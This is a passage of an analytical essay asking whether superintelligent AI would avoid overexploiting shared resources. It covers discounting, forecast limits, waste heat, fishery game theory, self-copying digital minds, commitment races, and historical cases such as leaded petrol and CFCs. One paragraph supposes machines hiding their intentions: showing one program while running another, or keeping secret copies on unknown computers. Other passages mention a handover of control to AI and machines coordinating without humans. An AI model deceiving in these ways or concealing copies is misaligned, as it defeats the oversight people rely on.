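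Like Häggström's paperclip maker, an impatient agent would judge any change to its goal by its current goal. It would count becoming more patient as a loss, because it would get fewer fish now to benefit years it cares little about. Self-improvement could therefore make its impatience more consistent without reducing it.

### The limits of foresight

Even a patient singleton can plan only for what it can foresee. Some systems are chaotic, which means a tiny error in measuring their present state grows until the forecast is useless. The growth rule for the lake can produce chaos if the population is updated once a year and the growth rate is much higher, as it might be for an insect with one generation a year. At a growth rate of 300%, the population rises and falls without settling into a pattern, and any small error in the count doubles each year on average. An agent that knew the rule exactly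 and the population to one part in a million could forecast it for about 20 years. Measurements a million times more precise would add only about 20 more years.

A superintelligence could often plan well without such forecasts. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next January, but people in cold countries still buy coats. If the insects ate crops, the singleton could store food or keep their numbers low without knowing how many there would be in 40 years. But storing food uses resources every year, and the food may never be needed, so an impatient agent would store too little. Controlling a system may be difficult too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse.

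*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists several difficulties besides chaos that analysis alone cannot solve. A situation may lie far outside an agent's experience, or the process behind it may change before the agent has learned how it works. In other cases, nobody can list all the possible outcomes or do more than guess their probabilities. New technologies often present several of these difficulties, since nobody has a record of their effects over decades or across the planet.

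A superintelligence would probably be better than humans at spotting the dangers of a new technology, but it would also invent more technologies. Suppose each new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing irreparable damage. After 1,000 technologies, the chance that at least one has done so is 63%. A mind that made each technology ten times safer but introduced ten times as many would face the same 63% chance. To do better, it would have to hold some technologies back, as Bostrom's wise singleton does.

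The absence of rivals can make mistakes worse. If ten rival factory owners each try a different filter and one fails, the other nine can learn from it. If a single owner fits the same faulty filter in all ten factories, all ten pollute. A cautious superintelligence would run trials first, but rivals test some of the alternatives without anyone having to plan it.

Trials are most valuable before an irreversible step. Suppose that an agent would gain 100 by draining a lake to build on the site. The lake is equally likely to be worth 0 or 180, an average of 90, so draining it looks slightly better. However, a year's research would reveal the lake's true value, and the delay would reduce the agent's gain by 5. If the lake proved to be worth 180, the agent would keep it, and otherwise it would drain it and gain 100. Waiting therefore gives an average of 140, or 135 after subtracting the loss from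 the delay, compared with 100 for draining the lake immediately. A good planner would work this out, so intelligence does favour caution here, but only if the agent knows that it is uncertain about the lake, because an agent that was confidently wrong would see no reason to wait.

The arrival of a singleton could itself be irreversible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses moments of "lock-in", when a distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. Its examples include the creation of a permanent world government and a handover of control from humanity to AI. If a singleton began with a discount rate of 5%, no rival could remove it for emptying the lakes, and it would have little reason to change the rate.

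### Wisdom and questions without feedback

Johnson and colleagues treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that have no calculable answer: "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." Some of these strategies, such as a rule of thumb to avoid the worst case, deal with the problem itself. Others help people decide which rule to trust, notice what they do not know, and seek other points of view. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist needs more than medical knowledge to recognize that she should consult a much more junior colleague, who knows the patient's history better.

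They judged the AI systems of the time to be poor at this second kind of strategy, and noted that the systems often made up an answer when they should have admitted ignorance. Later systems may do better, but progress in wisdom is harder to check than progress in engineering. Someone who designs a bad filter finds out when the fish die, and a forecaster eventually learns whether the forecast was right. But no experiment can determine how much a fish in the year 2300 should matter compared with a fish today, and the whole plan for the lake depends on that. A mind could therefore become superhuman at every task that gives it feedback and still be no better than people at choosing a discount rate.

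Johnson and colleagues see a related problem in training. Developers usually train an AI system on its outputs, and an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A test of wisdom would have to examine the reasoning as well as the result. They doubt that any test could replace real-world experience, so they want AI to enter society slowly. They also ask how people would know if an AI became wiser than humans.

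Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful about what a wise machine would do. They think machines that reason wisely might care more about the common good, as people who reason wisely tend to. An AI could also put far more effort into a hard decision than any person can. But a singleton would lack some of the help that wise people rely on. The cardiologist, for example, had a colleague who knew something she did not. A singleton could consult copies of itself, but they would probably share its blind spots, and it might not think humans worth asking. Johnson and colleagues suggest that independently trained AI systems could challenge one another's reasoning, and a singleton could arrange this if it already suspected it might be wrong.

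### Waste heat

Better technology can replace a dirty fuel with a clean one, but it cannot eliminate waste heat. By the laws of physics, no engine can turn all its heat into useful work, and most useful work ends as heat too, as when a train's brakes turn its motion into heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated what would happen to a planet whose inhabitants used more energy every year.

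Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, including the night side. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 238 watts, or roughly 120,000 TW in total. Human energy use therefore adds about one part in 6,000 to the heat from the Sun, and Balbi and Lingam call its effect on the climate negligible compared with that of greenhouse gases.

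Steady growth would change this. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1,200 TW, or 60 times present energy use. Balbi and Lingam put average growth in the industrial era at about 2% a year. At that rate, energy use would reach 1,200 TW in ln 60 / ln 1.02 years, or about 207 years. A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1% more heat raises that temperature by about a quarter of 1%. For the Earth, this means a warming of about 0.7 °C. Their formula gives these times for larger amounts of warming:

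| Warming from waste heat | Energy use (TW) | Years at 2% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1,200 | 207 | 411 |
| 6 °C | 10,400 | 316 | 629 |
| 42 °C | 88,000 | 424 | 843 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its water. Humans would suffer long before that, but the first 6 °C might raise machines' cooling costs only modestly.

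Efficiency would only delay the problem. If engineers cut the waste heat per unit of energy used by 90%, 2% annual growth in energy use would cancel the improvement in 116 years.

Solar power is a partial exception. If dark ground would have absorbed the sunlight anyway, a solar panel on it adds no heat, because the energy does some work before it becomes heat. But most of the planet's surface and clouds reflect some light, and an efficient panel is dark. On average, perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collected. If they covered the planet, they would collect about 173,000 TW and warm it by some 27 °C. Growth of 2% a year would reach that limit in less than 500 years. Wind, tides and falling water may add no direct heat, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether they could supply enough energy for such growth.

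A singleton could shade the Earth with mirrors in space, although this would leave less sunlight for its solar panels. It could also move its factories, and the heat they release, off the planet. If it did this early enough, the Earth might stay cool and people might be better off. But even with expansion into space, growth could not continue forever. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years.

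The harm can be predicted with a one-page calculation, but it is distant. To an agent with a discount rate of 3%, £1 trillion of damage in 207 years counts as about £2 billion today. It might let the heat build up until the damage was close enough to matter, and by then it might have little time to move its factories.

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a civilisation whose energy use is growing: it makes its planet uninhabitable and dies out, it stops or nearly stops growing, or it expands into space. Physics does not require a singleton to keep growing. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, it would want more energy for as long as it could get any. If its goal were achievable with a fixed amount of energy, it could stop growing, and no rival would overtake it.

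## Theory: several superintelligences sharing one world

A singleton that leaves fish in its lake can count on catching them later. If a second superintelligence fishes the same lake, each will catch some of the fish the other leaves, so each has less reason to leave any. Both may foresee the decline in fish and want to prevent it, but they may lack the third requirement, a way to coordinate.

### The great fish war

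Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled this problem in *The Great Fish War*, at a time of international conflicts over fishing rights. The stock is 1 when the lake is full. If the users leave y in the water after a year's fishing, the next year's stock is y^a, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a stock of a quarter grows to a half in a year, so these fish breed much faster than those in the singleton's lake.

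A user who catches c gets a benefit of ln c, so doubling a catch adds the same benefit whether the catch was small or large. The user multiplies next year's benefit by a discount factor b, the following year's by b², and so on. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5%.

Suppose that every user takes a fixed fraction of whatever stock it finds. If this year's stock were 1% larger, each user would catch 1% more and the users would leave 1% more in the water. Next year's stock would then be about a% larger, and the stock after that about a²% larger. Adding up the discounted benefits gives 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab). The value of a stock x to a user is therefore ln x/(1 − ab), plus a constant. When a user decides how much to catch, it maximises

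ln c + [ab/(1 − ab)] ln y.

A slightly larger catch raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when y = c × ab/(1 − ab). If n users each catch c, the stock they started with was nc + y, so the share they leave in the water is

y/(nc + y) = ab/(n − (n − 1)ab).

*Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2012) gives the matching formula for the catch of each of n users. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, each user stops fishing when the remaining fish amount to about 0.9 times its own catch. A sole owner therefore leaves nearly half the stock to breed, while ten users with equal catches leave about 8%.

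The stock settles at the level where growth replaces the catch. When a = 0.5, this level happens to equal the share left: 0.475 for one user, 0.311 for two and 0.083 for ten. For a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes when full, the results are:

| Users | Settled stock (tonnes) | Total catch each year (tonnes) | Catch per user (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 249 | 249 |
| 2 | 311 | 214 | 107 |
| 10 | 83 | 76 | 7.6 |

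The ten users catch less than a third of what a single owner would get from the same lake. Like the ten factory managers, they have made no mistake. Each knows the growth rule, the size of the stock and how the others will respond to it, and each could have worked out the last row of the table before the fishing began.

Better forecasts wouldn't help. When Antoniadou and colleagues add random good and bad years to the model, each user still takes the same fraction of the stock. These variations change the value of the future by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone's catch, so even a user who could predict them all would fish as before.

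The problem is that the other users catch most of the extra fish that one user's restraint produces. With ten users, each takes about 9% of the stock. If one user's restraint adds a tonne to next year's stock, the other nine will catch about 825 kg of it, whereas a sole owner would keep the whole tonne.

In this version of the model, the users deplete the lake but never empty it. The fish can die out, however, if the stock multiplies by the same factor every year whatever its size, a case Amir and Nannerup (2000) consider in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. With b = 0.95, a stock that would grow by 8% a year without fishing would increase forever under a sole owner but die out under two separate users.

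Other models have several possible outcomes. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found that users who respond only to the current stock may take too few fish as well as too many, but they always get less benefit than they could have. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many equilibria. In some, the stock stays close to its best level for as long as one likes, but if there are enough users, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes as much as they can. In a model by Chlebicki and Lindensjö (2025), two users may take everything at once or both hold back until the stock rises above a threshold. If several outcomes are stable, the users' expectations of one another help determine which one they get, and superintelligences might be good at settling on a better one.

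Their technology could have the opposite effect by making even the last fish cheap to catch. Dasgupta and two other economists found that when harvesting becomes cheaper, a shared resource that nobody manages can be ruined.

### Overcrowding among minds that can copy themselves

A human population takes decades to double, but a digital one could double as fast as someone could find hardware for it. If it doubled every hour, one mind would become 2.5 billion in under 36 hours. Most of these minds would need a way to pay for their processors and electricity.

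The economist Robin Hanson explored such a population in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. His "ems" are emulations, computer models of particular human brains that think and work as the originals would. An employer who needs another good engineer can copy one. Hanson expects competition to push wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Economists call this state Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human populations tend to grow until food runs short. Hanson does not think such low wages would make the ems' lives miserable.

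A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that when N million copies are working, each earns 100/√N dollars an hour, and that each costs 2 dollars an hour to run. The wage falls as N rises because the copies compete for the same work. The surplus is what they have left after paying their running costs:

| Copies (millions) | Hourly wage ($) | Surplus per copy ($) | Total surplus ($ millions an hour) |
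|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 800 |
| 625 | 4 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 1,600 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 800 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If anyone may make a copy and keep its surplus, copying continues as long as the wage is above 2 dollars. It stops at N = 2,500, where the surplus is zero. A single planner maximising the copies' total surplus, 100√N − 2N, would stop at N = 625. At that point, another million copies would earn a surplus of 2 million dollars an hour but lower the total wages of the existing 625 million by the same amount. Someone making copies for private gain would continue past that point because they ignore the loss to existing copies.

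The larger population is also more fragile. If the running cost rose by 10%, to 2.20 dollars, the wage would cover it for at most 2,066 million copies, and some 434 million would have to shut down. A population of 625 million could pay the higher cost and each copy would still have 1.80 dollars an hour left. All the copies could foresee the danger, but if one decided not to copy itself, another's copies could fill the space.

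Some humans might benefit from this kind of overcrowding. Those who owned land or machinery would pay less for the copies' labour as wages fell, so they might prefer 2,500 million copies to 625 million. Humans who lived on wages would have to compete with minds that work for 2 dollars an hour, and all humans would have to live alongside the power stations.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that digital minds could reach a Malthusian state abruptly. They draw a comparison with state support for children. Many rich countries let people have as many children as they can, and the state helps when parents cannot provide. This arrangement would collapse if parents could create any number of children at will and some were more eager to do so than others. They therefore think a society may need a population policy before digital minds arrive, such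 as requiring anyone who wants to create a new mind to meet certain conditions. A country that imposed such rules alone might lose business to one without them. They warn that competition between jurisdictions could also weaken laws on the treatment of digital workers.

The calculation assumes that each copy, or its maker, wants a surplus of its own. Copies that shared a single goal would stop at whatever number served that goal best. But if even one in a million minds in an otherwise restrained population keeps copying itself whenever it has the resources, its descendants will eventually fill all the remaining room.

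### Selection for speed and growth

Selection of this kind doesn't require anyone to want the result. Hanson (1998) applied the idea to space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagined colonists who send "seeds" to nearby stars, each of which grows into a colony and launches its own seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose way of life spreads fastest, because the others will have fallen behind.

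Suppose suitable stars are 10 light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. One group of colonists strips whatever it can from each star system in 5 years and moves on. Another spends 50 years developing each system carefully before moving on. The first group advances 10 light years every 25 years, and the second advances the same distance every 70. After 1,000 years, the first group's frontier is 400 light years from home and the second's is only about 143. The second group may be wiser by any ordinary standard, but it will find that the first has already stripped the stars ahead of it.

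The argument is weaker if careful colonists can spread quickly too. A few seeds might need only a small part of a system's material, so a patient civilisation could claim stars at full speed and use the rest slowly. This strategy would fail if burning more material made the seeds much faster, or if a later arrival could easily take a star from its owner. The damage therefore depends on physics that nobody yet knows, and on whether the colonists can agree on who owns what. Hanson (2008) himself argues that the mix of descendants who plunder their surroundings as fast as possible and those who seek sustainable development will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

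Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, sees a similar process in markets. He supposes that programmers have solved the usual problem of giving a machine the right goal, and that superintelligence develops inside companies that compete with little government interference. A company grows mainly from the earnings it keeps after wages, payments to owners and lenders, wear on its equipment, and taxes. Companies that keep more will grow faster, and in the long run they will make up most of the economy, whatever their founders intended.

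Small differences in growth can have this effect. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows 8% a year and the other 5%, the first will be about 17 times as large after a century. After ten years it will be only a third larger, which may give governments time to respond. But some economists expect much faster growth after machines replace human labour. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by Hanson that the economy could then double every year or even every month, and selection might speed up with it.

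Pueyo expects these companies to use resources very efficiently, but he doubts that this would protect the environment. A company that halves the energy it needs for each product and then makes three times as many products uses 50% more energy. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency leads to more use. Better technology might also remove some of companies' current reasons to preserve nature. If companies could make a good substitute for an overfished species, they would no longer need the fish.

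Company owners would not be safe either. A company that pays dividends grows more slowly than one that reinvests the money, so companies owned by nobody, or by other companies, would tend to outcompete it. Most of what they made would go to one another, and their growth would serve no purpose. Pueyo compares people who lived on company profits to parasites. Parasites often die young but survive as a group by breeding quickly, which people could not do.

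Much of this follows from Pueyo's thought experiment removing almost all of today's political limits. Governments now tax companies, break some up and ban certain kinds of waste. Pueyo replies that global competition already makes such limits harder to impose, and that they will be harder still once societies depend on machines to make decisions. He proposes changing what the economy rewards, for example by steering customers towards companies that pay good wages and use few resources. He makes a plausible case that competition could favour growth even if every machine did what its owner asked. How far that growth would go depends on whether governments, or the machines themselves, can agree to limit it.

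### Why superintelligences might cooperate better than people

People often fail to agree because they cannot trust one another to keep promises. Superintelligences might have better ways of making promises believable. The lake example shows how much this could help. Suppose all the users had to fix their catches for every future year in advance. Nobody could then respond to a larger stock by fishing more, so a user who left an extra tonne in the water would keep the whole benefit. Amir and Nannerup show that two users who commit in this way choose the same total catch as a single owner would, even though neither cares about the other. By the same reasoning, each of the ten users would catch 25 tonnes a year instead of 7.6.

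Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could collect such plans and penalise anyone who departed from them. The scheme works less well when the stock's growth is uncertain, because a fixed plan cannot adjust to a bad year. Superintelligences might instead sign a contract that covered thousands of contingencies and let a machine impose the penalties. Researchers have begun to test simple contracts between current AI agents.

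Users who expect to meet again can also do without a regulator. They can agree on moderate catches and threaten to return to the fish war for good if anyone takes more. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) works out when such threats succeed. With two users and a = 0.5, the threat secures the best possible catch if their discount factor is above about 0.55, so it works for users with b = 0.95. These threats depend on users remembering who took what. Of the arrangements that Amir and Nannerup compare, the worst is the one in which users see the current stock but ignore who took what in the past. These users do worse than those who commit to their catches at the start without seeing how the stock changes.

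Threats may work less well in large groups. In *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson (1997) studied fish that move freely between the users' waters and concluded that, at reasonable discount rates, threats can sustain cooperation only in a fairly small group. This matters if there are millions of copies of a superintelligence, unless most of them act as one.

Unlike people, software can show others the program that will make its decisions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described what he called program equilibrium. Suppose two fishers each choose between a small catch and a large one, and a large catch pays better whatever the other does. Each fisher hands the decision to a program that can read the other fisher's program. Such a program might take the small catch if the other is an exact copy of itself, and the large catch otherwise. If both fishers submit this program, both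 take the small catch, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

The test for an exact copy is fragile, because two programs that mean the same thing but differ by a comma would fail it. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and others proposed a more flexible program, which takes the small catch if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will too. Two such programs will both take the small catch if they can search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs will take the small catch". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and take the small catch, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem the statement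 is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and take the small catch.

Superintelligences could go further and merge. Two machines with different goals might jointly build a successor that gives each goal an agreed weight, then hand over their resources to it. The successor would have no rival, so it could manage the lake as a sole owner would. Similarly, Sinn (1984) found that firms pumping from connected oil deposits, where oil seeps from one firm's holding to another's, have strong incentives to merge.

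### Why they might still fail

Merging is also a social dilemma, because each user would like the others to merge without it. If nine of the ten users of the lake merge and the tenth refuses, the lake has two users, who catch 107 tonnes a year each. The nine split their 107 tonnes and get about 12 each, which is better than the 7.6 they had before. The one that stayed out keeps all of its 107 tonnes, more than four times what it would have received if all ten had merged.

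A user might secure that position by committing itself first. In the example of the ten factories on a river, each factory pays 100 a year if nobody fits a filter and 60 if everybody does. If three owners irrevocably commit to never fitting one, the other seven can still gain by agreeing to fit filters. Each of the seven would pay 60 for the filter and 30 for the damage done by the three, which is 10 less than with no filters at all. The three who refused would each pay only 30. If a fourth owner also refused, the remaining six would each pay 100 with filters and gain nothing from an agreement. There is room for only three free-riders, so every owner has reason to commit early. If four or more do so at once, all ten may end up paying 100.

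The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem "commitment races" in 2019. It counts especially against the view that intelligence brings restraint, because the winner may be whoever commits before thinking carefully or finding out what the others have done. Faster minds would commit sooner. The owners could avoid the problem if each promised at the outset to fit a filter only if all ten did, or to refuse any deal with owners who had rushed to commit. But such a promise is also an early commitment, and it helps only if the others learn of it before they make theirs.

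Reading one another's programs would be less useful if a machine could hide its intentions. It might display one program and run another, or keep a second copy of itself on computers that nobody else knew about. Even an honest machine might be hard to read. The programs in the proofs are a few lines long, whereas the behaviour of a present AI system depends on billions of numbers that its designers only partly understand. Superintelligences could build themselves to be easier to check, and would benefit if others cooperated only with machines they could check. It is unclear whether they would get better at detecting deception faster than others got better at deceiving them, since both sides would be superintelligent.

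Threats have the same weakness. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* describes two decades of research in which cooperation depends on believable punishment for anyone who takes too much. Users can punish cheating only if they notice it. If a fish stock falls after a bad year, each user may suspect the others of secret fishing, and the agreement may collapse even though everyone kept it. A cheat may also do so much damage in one step that no later punishment matters. The threat of retaliatory overfishing would not deter an agent that could take the whole stock and leave for another star.

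Newcomers can undo an agreement among those already present. If the ten users merged and let the stock recover to 475 tonnes, the lake would attract an eleventh user, which would not be bound by their agreement. Once it started fishing, the stock would settle at 311 tonnes, and the newcomer would take half of the yearly catch. The same could happen to an agreement on copying, because a company that had not signed it could build a new mind and let that mind copy itself. To prevent this, the members would have to control who could build a superintelligence or use the lake, and would need enough power to enforce their decisions everywhere, which would make them close to a singleton.

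An agreement that did hold would protect its members' interests, and humans might not be members. If the ten factory owners agreed to fit filters for their own sake, any benefit to the village downstream would be accidental. Pueyo makes the same point about automated companies, which might coordinate to deal with a shortage of resources without leaving any for people. Humans could ask to join, but they could not prove their intentions by showing their code, and might have little to offer that the machines could not get more easily elsewhere.

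Cooperation among the machines could even leave people worse off. Ten rivals might bid against each other for the village's land, or for its permission to build a dam, and the villagers could ask for clean water in return. If the ten had merged, the villagers would have only one bidder and might get less.

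## The human record: which problems were foreseen, and which were solved

The lake and its ten users are invented, but humans have faced real problems of the same kind and solved some of them. In each case we can ask whether people foresaw the harm, whether they wanted to avoid it, and whether they were able to.

Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without leaded petrol, so historical cases are weaker evidence than an experiment. The famous cases also probably give too bleak a picture, because a harm that someone foresaw and avoided, such as a solvent that a company tested and decided not to sell, leaves little trace. Comparing cases is still informative. Governments took 13 years from the first clear warning to agree on limits for the chemicals that destroy ozone, and almost a century to get rid of leaded petrol. People were no more intelligent in one case than in the other, so something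 else must explain the difference.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the first sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that the new fuel could seriously endanger public health. A few months later Midgley himself was recovering from lead poisoning. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that the damage would build up so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

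Clark's warning was right, but leaded petrol for cars remained on sale somewhere in the world for almost 99 years after it. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

The harm was only partly foreseen, because Henderson could not show how much damage a small daily dose would do. The people best placed to find out had little reason to. For about four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research and maintained that small amounts of lead were harmless. General Motors also knew that alcohol prevented knocking, but lead was cheaper to use and the company could patent it. Drivers had no strong reason to object either, since each got a smoother engine while the lead spread to everyone nearby.

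The remedy came partly by accident. In the 1970s American carmakers had to reduce other exhaust pollutants, so they fitted catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Most new cars from 1975 therefore needed unleaded petrol. As sales of leaded petrol declined, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. The fall was hard to attribute to anything else, and regulators tightened the limits on lead in petrol.

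### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were safe to breathe in ordinary amounts, so they solved the dangers people knew about.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

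So for more than 40 years, people did the damage without knowing it. A much more intelligent chemist might have made the connection decades earlier, so this case supports the common intuition about superintelligence better than the others do.

Governments acted quickly once they knew about the damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987. Every member of the United Nations later joined. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

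The incentives to limit CFCs were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that limiting them would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion even if no other country did the same, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. In the example of the ten factories, this would be like a filter that costs its owner 60 and saves that owner about 4,000, so the owner would fit it whatever the others did.

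The Montreal Protocol made joining attractive to countries with less to gain. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to help pay poorer countries' costs. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

### Carbon dioxide and dirty air

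The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. He expected the doubling to take a very long time and thought a warmer climate might be pleasant. By 1965, scientific advisers were warning the US president about warming from carbon dioxide, and in 1992 most of the world's governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change.

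Emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to 25 billion in 2000, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), in which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, summarises an annual international study. The projection for 2026 is 38.2 billion tonnes. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Humanity can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. At the 2026 rate, it will emit that much in less than four years.

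Fossil fuel CO₂ emissions in 2026 are projected to be 0.4% lower than in 2025, which would be the first fall since 2020. The projection ranges from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise, so emissions could still increase. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) reports that Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the study, attributes about half of the projected fall to the war in Iran and the resulting oil shortage. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists earlier dips in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions grew again after each one.

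Since at least 1992, ignorance has not been the main obstacle to reducing emissions. Reductions cost money now, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Fossil fuels also supply most of the world's energy, so cutting their use affects far more people than replacing the gas in refrigerators.

Some progress has been possible despite this dilemma. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while continuing to grow, compared with 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions. Growth in total emissions has also slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year in the most recent one.

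Burning fuel also kills people much sooner, through smoke and fine particles. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths. Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.9 million, household smoke for 2.8 million and ground-level ozone for 470,000, with some deaths counted under more than one cause. Estimates vary with the method. WHO's *Second global conference on air pollution and health* gives about seven million deaths a year, while a UNEP assessment described by allAfrica attributes 6.4 million deaths in 2025 to outdoor pollution and another 2 million to household pollution.

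The deaths at home differ from the case of the factory and the village because families who cook over wood or dung breathe their own smoke. Many know that it makes them cough but can't afford a cleaner stove or fuel. Money would therefore help more than better information, though information would help some families.

Outdoor pollution is more like the ten factories. The UNEP assessment estimates that every dollar spent on tackling climate change and air pollution together would return about $15 in benefits, or about $4 excluding benefits that have no market price, such as longer lives. Elliott Harris, one of its chairs, said investors had not rushed in because the returns go to health systems, employers and people spared climate damage "rather than landing on a single balance sheet". In a city, the people who bear the costs of cutting pollution are sometimes also the ones who benefit. After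 smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners in December 1952, Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956. Londoners produced much of the smoke they breathed, and one government could make rules for all of them.

### Population

In 1968, when the world had about 3.5 billion people, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were terrible famines, but nothing on that scale. Plant breeders had already developed much higher-yielding wheat, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich foresaw population growth fairly well but was wrong about how people would respond to it.

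The same year, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that freedom to have children would ruin everyone. Parents decide how many children to have, but everyone shares the crowding, so he expected appeals to conscience to fail and called for coercion that people had agreed to. His reasoning resembles that of the ten factory managers, but it assumes that parents would go on wanting large families.

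The global birth rate has fallen. Women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the average at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, close to the 2.1 that would keep a population steady in the long run. In most countries, parents chose smaller families as fewer children died, more girls stayed at school, contraception became easier to get and city life made children more expensive. Few did so to prevent overcrowding. Brazil's birth rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to fewer than two without any national policy to limit births.

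China is the main exception. Its government began a strong campaign for smaller families in the 1970s and limited most couples to one child from 1980. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* (2026) notes that China's birth rate fell as far in seven years as India's did in about 35. Planning can therefore lower birth rates quickly, but in China it involved forced abortions and sterilisations, and the government now encourages births.

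The latest United Nations projection, as of October 2026, is that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% in its projections a decade earlier. Most of the growth up to 2054 will come from the many young people already alive, who will have children even if each family is small.

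Some researchers expect the peak much sooner. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think the world's birth rate has probably just fallen below the level needed to replace each generation. If the trend continues, the population would peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

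A smaller population would not necessarily use fewer resources. Frank Swiaczny, a population researcher quoted by Rhein-Zeitung, says that the richest tenth of people use about half of all resources consumed, while the poorer half use less than a tenth.

Humanity may therefore avoid the worst overcrowding without having planned to. This offers little reassurance about digital minds. People have fewer children partly because raising a child takes years of work, and a mind that could copy itself in an hour might not have that reason to stop.

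### Would a superintelligence find cheap substitutes?

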